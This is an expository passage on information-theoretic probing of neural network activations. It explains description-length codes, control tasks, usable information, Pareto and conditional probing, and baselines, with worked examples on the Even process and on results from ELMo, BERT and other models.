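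But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so she must also convey it. If this took no bits, a probe large enough to memorise every label would reduce the message to nothing. Blier and Ollivier (2018), whose codes Voita and Titov adopted, point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that the average saving per label can't exceed the mutual information between labels and inputs. For the causal states of the Even process, this limit is 0.918 bits for every injective encoding. Codelengths for such encodings can therefore differ only in the number of bits needed to convey the probe.

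### Two-part and variational codes

The most direct approach is for Alice to send the probe's parameters $\theta$ first and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i).$$

At 32 bits per parameter, describing a neural probe takes far more bits than the probe can save. A two-layer probe with 17,411 parameters would take 557,152 bits to describe, and it could save at most 918 bits on 1,000 labels from the Even process. Blier and Ollivier give a similar figure for image classifiers. For a standard set of 50,000 images, the parameters of a network with a million weights take about 200 times as many bits as the labels.

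Most weights don't need 32 bits, because small changes to them barely affect the predictions. The variational code exploits this. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Alice then chooses another distribution $\beta$, which is only as narrow as good predictions require, and the codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \int \beta(\theta)\, L_\theta \, d\theta.$$

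Here $L_\theta$ is the code length of the labels when the probe has weights $\theta$, and the integral averages this length over $\beta$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the code length of the probe. It is zero for a weight that keeps its prior distribution. If the prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, narrowing it to a standard deviation of 1/8 around the same mean adds about 2.3 bits. Training minimises the whole expression, so a weight becomes more precise only if this saves at least as many bits on the labels as it adds to the probe. Voita and Titov use a version that also removes units the probe does not need.

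### The cost of the Even process's causal states

A two-part code for the binary fraction can be worked out by hand. Suppose Alice has 1,000 ten-symbol pasts from the Even process, each containing at least one 0, and wants to send their causal states. Without the activations, she can use only the fact that A occurs twice as often as B, so she needs about 918 bits.

With the activations, she can describe a step probe instead. She and Bob can both list the 231 possible values of the fraction in order, so a cut could go in any of the 230 gaps between neighbouring values. Naming one gap takes $\log_2 230 \approx 7.85$ bits, so naming nine takes about 71. She needs a few more bits to tell Bob how many cuts there are and which state comes first. He can then work out all 1,000 labels.

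Suppose instead that the labels come from a coin flip for each of the 231 endings. Sending them without the activations takes 1,000 bits. Describing 115 cuts would take about 900 bits, so Alice uses fewer bits by sending a lookup table with one bit for each ending, or 231 bits in total. The codelengths, 71 bits for the earlier task and 231 for this one, distinguish two tasks on which a large probe is equally accurate.

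Codelength also distinguishes encodings that hold the same information. If an encoding contains the fraction and a parity bit, there are 231 possible cuts, 230 on the fraction and one on the parity bit, and Alice only has to name the cut on the parity bit. If a secret key instead shuffles the 231 values of the fraction, neighbouring values no longer belong to similar pasts. The two states then alternate along the line almost at random, so Alice again has to send a table.

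| Encoding | What Alice sends | Codelength for 1,000 causal states |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction and parity bit | One cut | 8 bits |
| Fraction | Nine cuts | 71 bits |
| Fraction with its values shuffled | A table of 231 entries | 231 bits |

All three encodings are injective, so a probe with unlimited capacity would score 100% on each. The codelength measures how much of the decoding is left to the probe.

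Meaningless labels can be compressed too, so it is more useful to compare the codelengths themselves than the savings. Using the fraction saves Alice 847 bits on the causal states and 769 on the coin flips, a small difference. With a million labels, she would save nearly all the bits in both cases, because a table of 231 entries covers any number of pasts.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, conveys the probe without ever sending its weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights, the training procedure and any random numbers it uses. They also divide the data into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The procedure then runs as follows:

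1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with the uniform code.
2. Both train the same probe on that block. Since they have the same data and the same procedure, they get the same weights.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the second block. Labels that it predicts well cost little.
4. Both retrain on the first two blocks together, Alice encodes the third block with the new probe, and so on to the end.

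The total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_s}(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid a_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}),$$

where $\theta_s$ stands for the weights after training on the first $t_s$ examples. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time, which gives eleven blocks in all. Any ordinary probe can be scored in this way by training it eleven times or so.

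A simple learner for the coin-flip labels on the 231 endings remembers the label of every ending it has seen and guesses at 50% for the rest. If the blocks end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000, the first block takes 125 bits to encode. About half of new pasts then still have an unfamiliar ending, so the second block takes about 63 bits on average. The share of unfamiliar endings falls to 29% for the third block, which takes 72 bits, and to 12% for the fourth, which takes 58. The total is just under 320 bits.

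A learner that looks for cuts would do much better on the causal states. The state is constant on each of ten intervals of the fraction, and the first 125 labels include examples from 9.6 of these intervals on average, so few of the remaining 875 labels would take many bits to encode.

For Mess3 the labels are continuous belief vectors, so Alice has to round them, and the codelength depends on how finely she does so. The number of bits she saves compared with always predicting the average belief hardly depends on the rounding. If the probe's errors are roughly normal, she saves about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\text{variance}/\text{mean squared error})$ bits per coordinate, or 3.3 bits for a probe that explains 99% of the variance.

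### Probe size and number of examples

Before 2020, researchers who wanted probes to distinguish real labels from random ones either made the probe smaller or gave it less training data. Voita and Titov argue that the results of both methods depend on the strength of the regularity that links activations to labels. Description length increases with the size of the probe under the variational code and with the number of examples the probe needs under the online code, and these two contributions are closely related.

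The relation is exact in a simple case. Suppose the probe family has $M$ members, all equally plausible at the start, and one of them is always right. Naming it takes $\log_2 M$ bits. Online, the learner can let all members vote on each label and discard those that turn out wrong. If a share $s$ of the remaining members voted for the correct label, the label costs $-\log_2 s$ bits, and the number of remaining members shrinks by the factor $s$. Adding up the costs gives

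$$\log_2 \frac{M}{M_{\text{left}}},$$

where $M_{\text{left}}$ is the number of members that survive to the end. If one survives, the total is again $\log_2 M$. The bits that Alice would have spent on naming the probe now pay for labels that the learner could not yet predict.

The coin-flip table is such a case, with $M = 2^{231}$. If the learner updates after every label instead of after every block, each new ending takes one bit and each repeat takes none. A sample of 1,000 pasts contains about 214 of the 231 endings, so the online code length is about 214 bits. Sending the table takes 231 bits because it includes the roughly 17 endings that don't appear in the sample.

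For a model with $k$ continuous parameters, Grünwald and Roos show that two-part, Bayesian and online codes all add about

$$\frac{k}{2} \log_2 n$$

bits to the cost of the data under the best-fitting parameters. In a two-part code, $n$ examples determine each parameter to a precision of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to write down. In the online code, a model fitted to $i$ examples loses about $k/(2i)$ nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) on the next label, and the sum of these losses over all $i$ comes to the same amount.

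This result holds for well-behaved statistical families, which do not include neural networks. Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, in 22.2 kilobits with the variational code and 4.1 with the online code. The two codes have agreed much better for probes, but this is an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

### Voita and Titov's results on ELMo

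Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, in which the control task gives each word a fixed random label. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo consists of word vectors that don't depend on the rest of the sentence, and layers 1 and 2 are recurrent. Each table cell gives the result for the real task first, then for the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational codelength (kilobits) | Online codelength (kilobits) |
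|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on the part-of-speech labels and the random control labels differs by less than six points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control labels, yet they take nearly twice as many bits. The variational code also shows how many of the probe's hidden units remain after training. On layer 1, the part-of-speech probe kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the control probe kept 272 and 260.

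Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Selectivity favoured layer 2 because words are harder to identify there. Codelength on the real task favours layer 1, at 96 kilobits against 115 for layer 2. The difficulty of identifying words is measured separately by codelength on the control task, which rises from 302 kilobits at layer 1 to 717 at layer 2. Reporting both codelengths is more informative than reporting a single difference, but it still doesn't show how much of layer 1's advantage comes from easier access to the word itself.

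The ranking of the two layers by accuracy changed with the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48 and layer 2 scored 97.31, but with another they scored 97.38 and 97.48. The ranking by codelength was the same for all five seeds.

Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten. Codelength was lower for the real labels in all ten, and the order of the layers by codelength never changed. On layer 1, the online codelength of the real task stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, while that of the random-label control ranged from 477 to 790. The ratio between the two tasks therefore depends considerably on the setting, even though their order does not. All ten probes were of the same general kind, so the test doesn't cover very different probe families.

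### Dependence on the prior and on training

A codelength depends on what Alice and Bob have agreed beforehand. Alice needs 71 bits to send nine cuts if she names them one by one. The order in which she names them is irrelevant, and a code that omits it needs only about 52 bits.

Other agreements change how encodings compare, as well as the total. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to describe labels by automata with two states and two symbols. There are 16 transition tables, so Alice can specify the Even process's table in four bits, and Bob can read the symbols off the fraction and run the automaton on them. The plain fraction then takes about as few bits to read as the encoding with a parity bit. The parity of all the 1s in the ending, which would need 175 cuts, also takes four bits. With a prior that includes the secret key, even the shuffled fraction would take few bits to read.

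*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) states the dependence formally. The description length of a function $f$ under a code $M$ is the length of the shortest hypothesis $h$ that yields it,

$$L_M(f) = \min_{h \,\mapsto\, f} -\log_2 \alpha_M(h),$$

where $\alpha_M$ is the prior that belongs to the code. A standard theorem says that two general-purpose programming languages disagree about description lengths by at most a constant, which becomes negligible for large enough data. That is little comfort in the present case, where a constant of 100 bits would outweigh the whole difference between 8 and 71. The choice needs a reason that comes from the question. If a researcher wants to know whether the network's next layer could use the state, a family that resembles what one layer can compute is a sensible choice, and a family of automata is not.

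In the online code, the training procedure takes the place of the prior. Blier and Ollivier note that a large network trained on very few examples overfits, so the first blocks take more bits to encode than they would under the uniform code. One of their image classifiers predicted better than chance after 1,000 examples but needed 5,000 to offset the extra bits it had used early on. A long codelength can therefore mean that the probe was badly trained at the start. Blier and Ollivier reduce the problem by letting Alice and Bob switch between models as the data accumulate.

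Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note a similar effect of the learning rate. A high rate may produce a better final model but a longer codelength, because the early predictions were worse. They consider this dependence legitimate because training procedures differ in how efficiently they use data, but it means researchers must hold the procedure fixed when they compare networks.

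### Dependence on the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed a more serious difficulty in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, which is that the ranking of two encodings can reverse as the dataset grows. With 461 labelled words, the codelength was 885 nats for ELMo's layer 0 and 1,009 for layer 1, so the plain word vectors of layer 0 looked better. Layer 1 looked better with 474,838 words, when the codelengths were 92,403 nats for layer 0 and 52,649 for layer 1.

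In the Even process, the number of labels can determine which representation gives the shorter code. Suppose one network stores only a parity bit that is wrong 5% of the time, and another stores the exact binary fraction. The noisy bit is easy to read, but correcting it takes 0.286 bits per label, however many labels Alice sends. The fraction requires 71 bits once. For 100 labels, the noisy bit gives the shorter code, at 29 bits against 71. Beyond about 250 labels, the fraction gives the shorter code, and for 1,000 labels the noisy bit requires 286 bits.

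As a remedy, Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length. The researcher first sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and then adds up only the loss above it:

$$L_{\text{surplus}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big[ L(i) - \varepsilon \big]_+ ,$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples and the brackets replace negative values by zero. Once the probe reaches the tolerance, more data leave the sum unchanged. If it never does, the result is only a lower bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 461 words gave lower bounds for every layer of ELMo, so there was no ranking to misread. The full dataset gave 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, and layer 0 had still not reached the tolerance.

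Subtracting a tolerance matters most when the labels remain uncertain even for a perfect probe. If the labels were Mess3's hidden states, no probe could predict them all, and the ordinary codelength would grow with every new example. Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's own test loss instead:

$$L_{\text{excess}} = L_{\text{online}} - n \, L_{\text{test}}.$$

This measure does not require choosing a tolerance or estimating the best achievable loss. However, a probe that learns nothing also has an excess near zero, so researchers comparing encodings would have to report the test loss as well.

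### Easy inputs and untrained networks

A short codelength shows that the labels are easy to read from the activations, but they may already have been easy to read from the input. The binary fraction only shifts digits, yet it reduces the codelength of 1,000 causal states from 918 bits to 71. A network with a codelength of 71 bits would have done no more than store the symbols in order, while one with a codelength of 8 bits would have made the state easier to read. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by also measuring the codelength on the input symbols.

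Voita and Titov made this kind of comparison with a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but had random matrices in place of all the weights above them. On part-of-speech labels from a larger collection of text, the probe reached 97.8% accuracy on layer 1 of the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. The codelengths were further apart, at 192 and 294 kilobits. Here are the online codelengths for several tasks, with the random network's saving over plain word vectors as a share of the trained network's saving.

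| Task | Word vectors | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Share of saving without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Relations between nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 58% |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 9% |

Voita and Titov report results as ratios to the uniform code, and by that measure the random network gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. In bits, however, it achieves well over half of the trained network's saving on three of these tasks. Random recurrent layers mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, which gives the probe most of what it needs for parts of speech but is nearly useless for phrase types. We could not have learned this from the 192-kilobit codelength without the other two columns.

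For causal states too, the evidence about the effect of training is the difference between the codelengths for the trained and untrained networks, measured with the same probe on the same pasts.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The online code has become the usual choice because it works with any standard probe. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to measure how well models of word formation encode features of speech sounds. It reports the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength, which allows comparisons between languages with datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because ordinary classifiers can score about as well on representations of random data as on real ones. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova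 and colleagues (2026) use description length to test how well the words highlighted by an explanation, rather than activations, predict whether a model relied on the supplied text or on its own knowledge. They also use mutual information, which does not account for complexity.

Donoway and colleagues apply the online code to whole language models during fine-tuning to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one. Probing raises a similar question on a smaller scale, which is whether a probe reads a parity that the network has stored or learns to compute it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the shortest description available to an observer with limited computing time into a structural part and a random part, and the division shifts as the observer gets more time.

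Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probed a small version of Chronos, Amazon's model for forecasting time series. They fed it pure sine waves and asked whether a linear probe could tell higher frequencies from lower ones. Their score is the fraction of bits saved,

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{online}}}{L_{\text{uniform}}},$$

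and it was close to 1 in all four blocks of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the forecast. At the output layer it was lower, especially for low frequencies.

For their control, Pagani and colleagues drew a new random label for every example, and the probe saved nothing. They take this as confirmation that the probe is selective, but no other result was possible. Blier and Ollivier prove that for $n$ labels drawn independently and uniformly from $K$ classes, the probability is at least $1 - 2^{-\delta}$ that every code, whatever it does with the inputs, needs at least

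$$n \log_2 K - \delta - 1$$

bits. With 1,000 coin flips, the chance that any method saves more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand. Like the shuffled control for belief states, this one mainly guards against faults in the experiment. Pagani and colleagues report no untrained version of Chronos, and the frequency of a clean sine wave is easy to compute from the samples themselves, so the high scores leave open how much the trained model contributed.

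## Information for an unlimited and for a limited observer

Pimentel and colleagues regard probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a network's activations and a property, so they prefer the most accurate probe, however complex it is. They reject the view behind small probes, selectivity and codelength, which is that an encoding should not be credited with computation done by the probe.

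### Mutual information and the most accurate probe

Let $S$ be the causal state and $f(X)$ the activation vector for the past $X$. A probe $q$ gives each state a probability. Its average loss in bits on new pasts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(S \mid f(X))\big] = H[S \mid f(X)] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big],$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the state given the vector. The last term is never negative, so subtracting the loss from $H[S]$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The lower the loss, the tighter the bound. A deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

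Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes a property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because in information theory the two are the same. When a flexible probe mistook proper nouns ending in "s" for plurals, Hewitt and Liang counted the mistake against flexible probes. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this probe was more accurate overall and conclude that researchers need an even better one.

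Under injectivity, however, the quantity they want to estimate is the same for every network. If $f$ is injective, the vector determines the past and the past determines the state, so $H[S \mid f(X)] = 0$ and

$$I[S; f(X)] = H[S].$$

For long pasts of the Even process, an injective encoding of the past has 0.918 bits of mutual information with the causal state. A transformer is almost always injective after every block, trained or not, so this value is the same after every block. A network that keeps only the parity also has 0.918 bits. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has computed the state from one that has only stored the symbols.

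Some encodings have less mutual information with the causal state than an injective encoding does. One that keeps only the latest symbol has about 0.25 bits. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on this information, so probing can confirm what injectivity already guarantees but can't prove that an encoding has less.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical" under their own definition, because we already know the answer.

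### Gain over a control function

They propose measuring how much information the vectors have beyond some simpler summary. A control function $c$ takes the activation vector and throws part of its information away. The gain is

$$G = I[S; f(X)] - I[S; c(f(X))] = H[S \mid c(f(X))] - H[S \mid f(X)].$$

For words, the control function recovers the word from its vector and replaces it with a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the sentence. For pasts, a natural control function keeps only the last $k$ symbols. On the Even process, those symbols leave the state uncertain only if they are all 1s. The gain is 0.667 bits for $k=1$, 0.459 for $k=2$ and 0.230 for $k=4$. We can calculate these numbers without a network, and they are the same for every injective encoding.

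Pimentel and colleagues estimated the information gain of BERT over fixed word vectors in eleven languages, training 50 deep probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five languages and was largest in Korean, at 0.27 bits. The other six estimates were zero or negative because of errors in the probes. For grammatical dependencies, the gain was positive in all eleven languages and reached 0.55 bits in English. With perfect probes, these gains would measure only how much a word's grammatical role depends on the rest of its sentence.

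The estimate subtracts one probe's loss from another's, so its error is the difference between the two probes' errors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that this difference is small when both probes fit about equally well. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that control functions and control tasks turned out to be almost equivalent as criteria. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers study how easy information is to extract, but they offer no measure of ease.

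### Usable information

Such a measure appeared in the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer who can use only certain predictors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the probe family. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is the smallest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

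$$H_{\mathcal{V}}[S \mid f(X)] = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(S \mid f(X))\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}[S]$ is the same quantity for an observer who doesn't see the activations and has to make one fixed prediction. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(f(X) \to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}[S] - H_{\mathcal{V}}[S \mid f(X)].$$

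The observer must always be able to ignore the activations, for example by setting some weights to zero, so that the measured information is never negative.

An unlimited family contains the probe that outputs the true probabilities $p(\cdot \mid a)$ for every vector $a$. This probe's average loss is $H[S \mid f(X)]$, the lowest any probe can reach, so usable information equals ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can raise the remaining uncertainty but not lower it, so usable information never exceeds mutual information as long as the family can make any fixed prediction.

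A linear probe's $R^2$ on Mess3, the share of label variance that the linear regression explains, already measures usable information. Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals $R^2$ times the total variance of the labels when the labels are vectors of numbers, such as Mess3 belief states, and the family consists of normal distributions with a fixed variance whose mean is a linear function of the activations.

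Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose estimators do badly on high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. For a suitably limited linear family, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

### One threshold on two encodings

The activation can encode either the binary fraction of the Even process, as before, or the parity bit alone. The probe can split the activation into intervals with a limited number of thresholds and assign state A any probability in each interval.

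The best place for a single threshold on the fraction is 1/2. The threshold then reveals only the latest symbol, which provides 0.252 bits about the state. One threshold on the parity bit leaves no uncertainty about the state.

| Thresholds allowed | Usable bits, binary fraction | Usable bits, parity bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.459 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 0.689 | 0.918 |
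| No limit | 0.918 | 0.918 |

The best $m$ thresholds on the fraction are at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. With them, the probe can determine how many 1s follow the last 0, up to $m$. It therefore gets exactly as much information about the state as an observer who remembers only the last $m$ symbols.

Usable information can also differ between probes with the same accuracy. A single threshold on the fraction has an accuracy of 2/3, no better than always answering A, but it makes the probe certain about a third of the pasts. A third threshold adds 0.126 bits of usable information without improving accuracy.

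A later layer that converted the fraction into the parity bit would raise the usable information for one threshold from 0.252 to 0.918 bits. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example of the same effect. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the topic, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text.

This does not contradict the data processing inequality. Suppose a probe $q$ reads $t(a)$, the result of applying a processing step $t$ to $a$. An observer of $a$ who can compute $q(t(a))$ can do equally well, so processing gives that observer no advantage. An unlimited family always contains this combined function. In general, processing by $t$ can't increase usable information if the family contains $q(t(\cdot))$ for each of its members $q$. The single-threshold family fails this condition because reading the parity from the fraction takes many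 thresholds. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that for a limited observer, information can also depend on the order in which the data arrive.

### Usable information and codelength

Codelength and usable information both favor encodings that a simple probe can decode, but they treat the probe's complexity differently. Usable information ignores differences in complexity within the allowed family of probes and excludes every probe outside it. If we allow nine thresholds on ten-symbol pasts, the binary fraction and the parity bit both provide 0.918 usable bits, but their codelengths for 1,000 labels are 71 bits for the fraction and 8 for the parity bit. Codelength also indicates how many thresholds to use. For the fraction, the ninth threshold takes about 8 bits to describe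 and saves about 30 on 1,000 labels.

For large samples, usable information and description length are closely related. Once training has found the best probe in the family, encoding each new label takes $H_{\mathcal{V}}[S \mid f(X)]$ bits on average, so the codelength of $n$ labels is roughly $n$ times this number, plus the bits needed to identify the probe. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) call the two measures complementary, since usable information ignores how many examples a probe needs. They add that description length does not avoid the choice of a family, because its penalty for complexity plays a similar role.

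Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, built the number of examples into the definition. They measure the information available to an agent that starts with a prior and has seen a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ examples:

$$I_\theta(f(X) \to S \mid d_N) = H_\theta[S \mid d_N] - H_\theta[S \mid f(X), d_N].$$

Each term is the agent's average loss on new data. The result can be negative, because an agent with few examples and many activations may overfit and predict worse than it would without the activations. Pimentel and Cotterell observed negative values for BERT in languages with little data. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's family contains the true distribution, and usable information otherwise. Pimentel and Cotterell concede that the 2020 analysis described only this limit, where there is no reason to use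 a trained network. Adding up the agent's losses with activations after 0, 1, 2 and more examples gives the expected online codelength for a probe that retrains after every label.

*Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) applied this measure and linear probes to networks that take molecular graphs as input. For some chemical properties, untrained networks encoded as much information as pretrained ones. Probing with a limited observer therefore still requires an untrained baseline.

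### Accuracy across a range of complexities

In the threshold example, the comparison between encodings depends on how many thresholds the probe may use. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) avoids picking one limit by training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and one encoding dominates another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity. The paper summarizes each frontier by the area under it over a fixed range of complexity, called the hypervolume.

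The frontiers of two sources can cross, which a single score for each source would not show. A parity bit that is wrong 5% of the time allows 95% accuracy with one threshold, and adding thresholds does not raise this. The binary fraction allows 91.7% with four thresholds and 95.8% with six. The noisy bit is therefore the better source for a probe with up to five thresholds, and the fraction is better for a probe with more.

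Pimentel and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity is unavoidable because pursuing either goal alone gives an absurd result. If only accuracy matters, the measure is mutual information again, and no representation can beat the sentence itself. Maximizing simplicity favours one-hot vectors, which identify each word with a single 1. A word's identity is most of what a very simple probe can use, and a lookup table of words already gets about 86% of English parts of speech right.

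They measured a probe's complexity in several ways, including the nuclear norm of a linear probe's weight matrix (the sum of its singular values, which roughly measures its size) and how well the probe could fit its training set after they shuffled the labels. With the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors and fixed word vectors beat BERT at every complexity on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They attributed this to the task being too easy. When the probe had to reconstruct a sentence's whole grammatical tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fixed word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. In Marathi, which had little data, BERT remained slightly behind fixed word vectors, with 0.25 compared with 0.27.

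The frontier still depends on how complexity is defined. If a network's activations were all ten times larger, a linear probe could make the same predictions with weights ten times smaller. The nuclear norm of its weight matrix would fall by the same factor, but the rank would not change. Pimentel and colleagues call measuring complexity a very open problem and warn that the choice of measure affects what researchers find.

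Some comparisons hold regardless of the choice of probe. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random layers of image classifiers, using a linear decoder and a much wider nonlinear one. In 18 of 20 cases, the same layer's input was easier to recover with both decoders. Belinkov notes that several language studies also found similar rankings with simple and complex probes, although considering selectivity can reverse them.

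### What the activations add to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the network's score. For causal states, the baseline could be the same probe applied to the last few symbols. But the difference can be misleading when the activations and the baseline contain different parts of the answer.

Suppose a network stores one bit, $r$, which is 1 exactly when the latest symbol completes a pair of 1s. If $r = 1$, the state is A. Otherwise A and B are equally likely, so $r$ provides 0.252 bits about the state. The latest symbol also provides 0.252 bits, so subtracting one amount from the other gives zero. But together, $r$ and the latest symbol determine the state, because the process is in B exactly when the latest symbol is 1 and $r$ is 0.

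Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced, handles this case correctly. It trains one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the activations, and a second on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(f(X) \to S \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}[S \mid B] - H_{\mathcal{V}}[S \mid B, f(X)].$$

In the example, a linear probe can combine the two bits, and the result is 0.667 bits.

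Conditional probing also addresses a question left open by the control tasks on ELMo. Part-of-speech probes did better on layer 1 than on layer 2, but words were also easier to identify from layer 1. Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's word vectors as the baseline and measured how much usable information each layer added. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 was still ahead, as it was by codelength, but about half of its lead under subtraction came from easier access to the word. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the word vectors faded.

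A positive result does not show that the network computed the state. A probe with enough thresholds on the binary fraction gains up to 0.23 bits over a baseline of the last four symbols by reading older symbols and computing the parity from them itself.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the best score from a declared set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The normalized score is

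$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose a probe identifies the Even process's state 90% of the time. An observer who sees only the latest symbol can reach 66.7%, so the probe closes 70% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. An observer who sees the last three symbols can reach 83.3%, and against that baseline the probe closes only 40% of the gap. With the last four symbols, the observer can reach 91.7%, which is higher than the probe's accuracy, so the probe's score is not evidence of any information beyond recent symbols.

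Garg found a real case of this in a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the colour of other discs. A floor based on who placed each disc, ignoring all flips, was correct on about 80% of squares. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares reached only 74%. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" or "empty", labelled from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom.

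Results on different data should be compared with the highest achievable score, because this ceiling can change with the data. In a statistical task, Garg measured how much a transformer's activations improved on a simple baseline, and this gain in $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on noisier data. The largest possible gain fell by the same proportion, so the transformer still captured 95% of it. For processes with known causal states, researchers can compute the ceiling exactly.

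### Is ease of extraction a fact about the probe or the network?

One side of the dispute holds that limits on a probe are arbitrary. For any encoding that determines the causal state, we can design a family of probes for which reading the state is trivial, for example by giving every probe a built-in function that converts the binary fraction into the parity bit. The network would be the same, but the usable information for one threshold would rise to 0.918 bits. Ease of extraction therefore depends on both the encoding and the family. There is also no agreed scale of simplicity that singles out one family, as the nuclear norm and the rank illustrate. *Pareto Probing* also cites the argument that there is little reason to expect information in the inner layers to be linearly readable, because most networks do not train those layers to make it so.

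This objection is correct about limits that researchers choose for convenience. But without any limit, the only measure left is mutual information, which is the same for every injective encoding. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics of the 2020 argument but conclude that mutual information was never the goal of probing. They point out that a code assigning each sentence its own arbitrary integer has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, though BERT's vectors are far more useful.

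The best argument for limiting the probe is that later parts of the network have a fixed structure, and information they cannot extract from the activations cannot affect the output. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same structure as the component that would process the activations. Three of them had also worked on the 2020 paper that favoured the most accurate probe.

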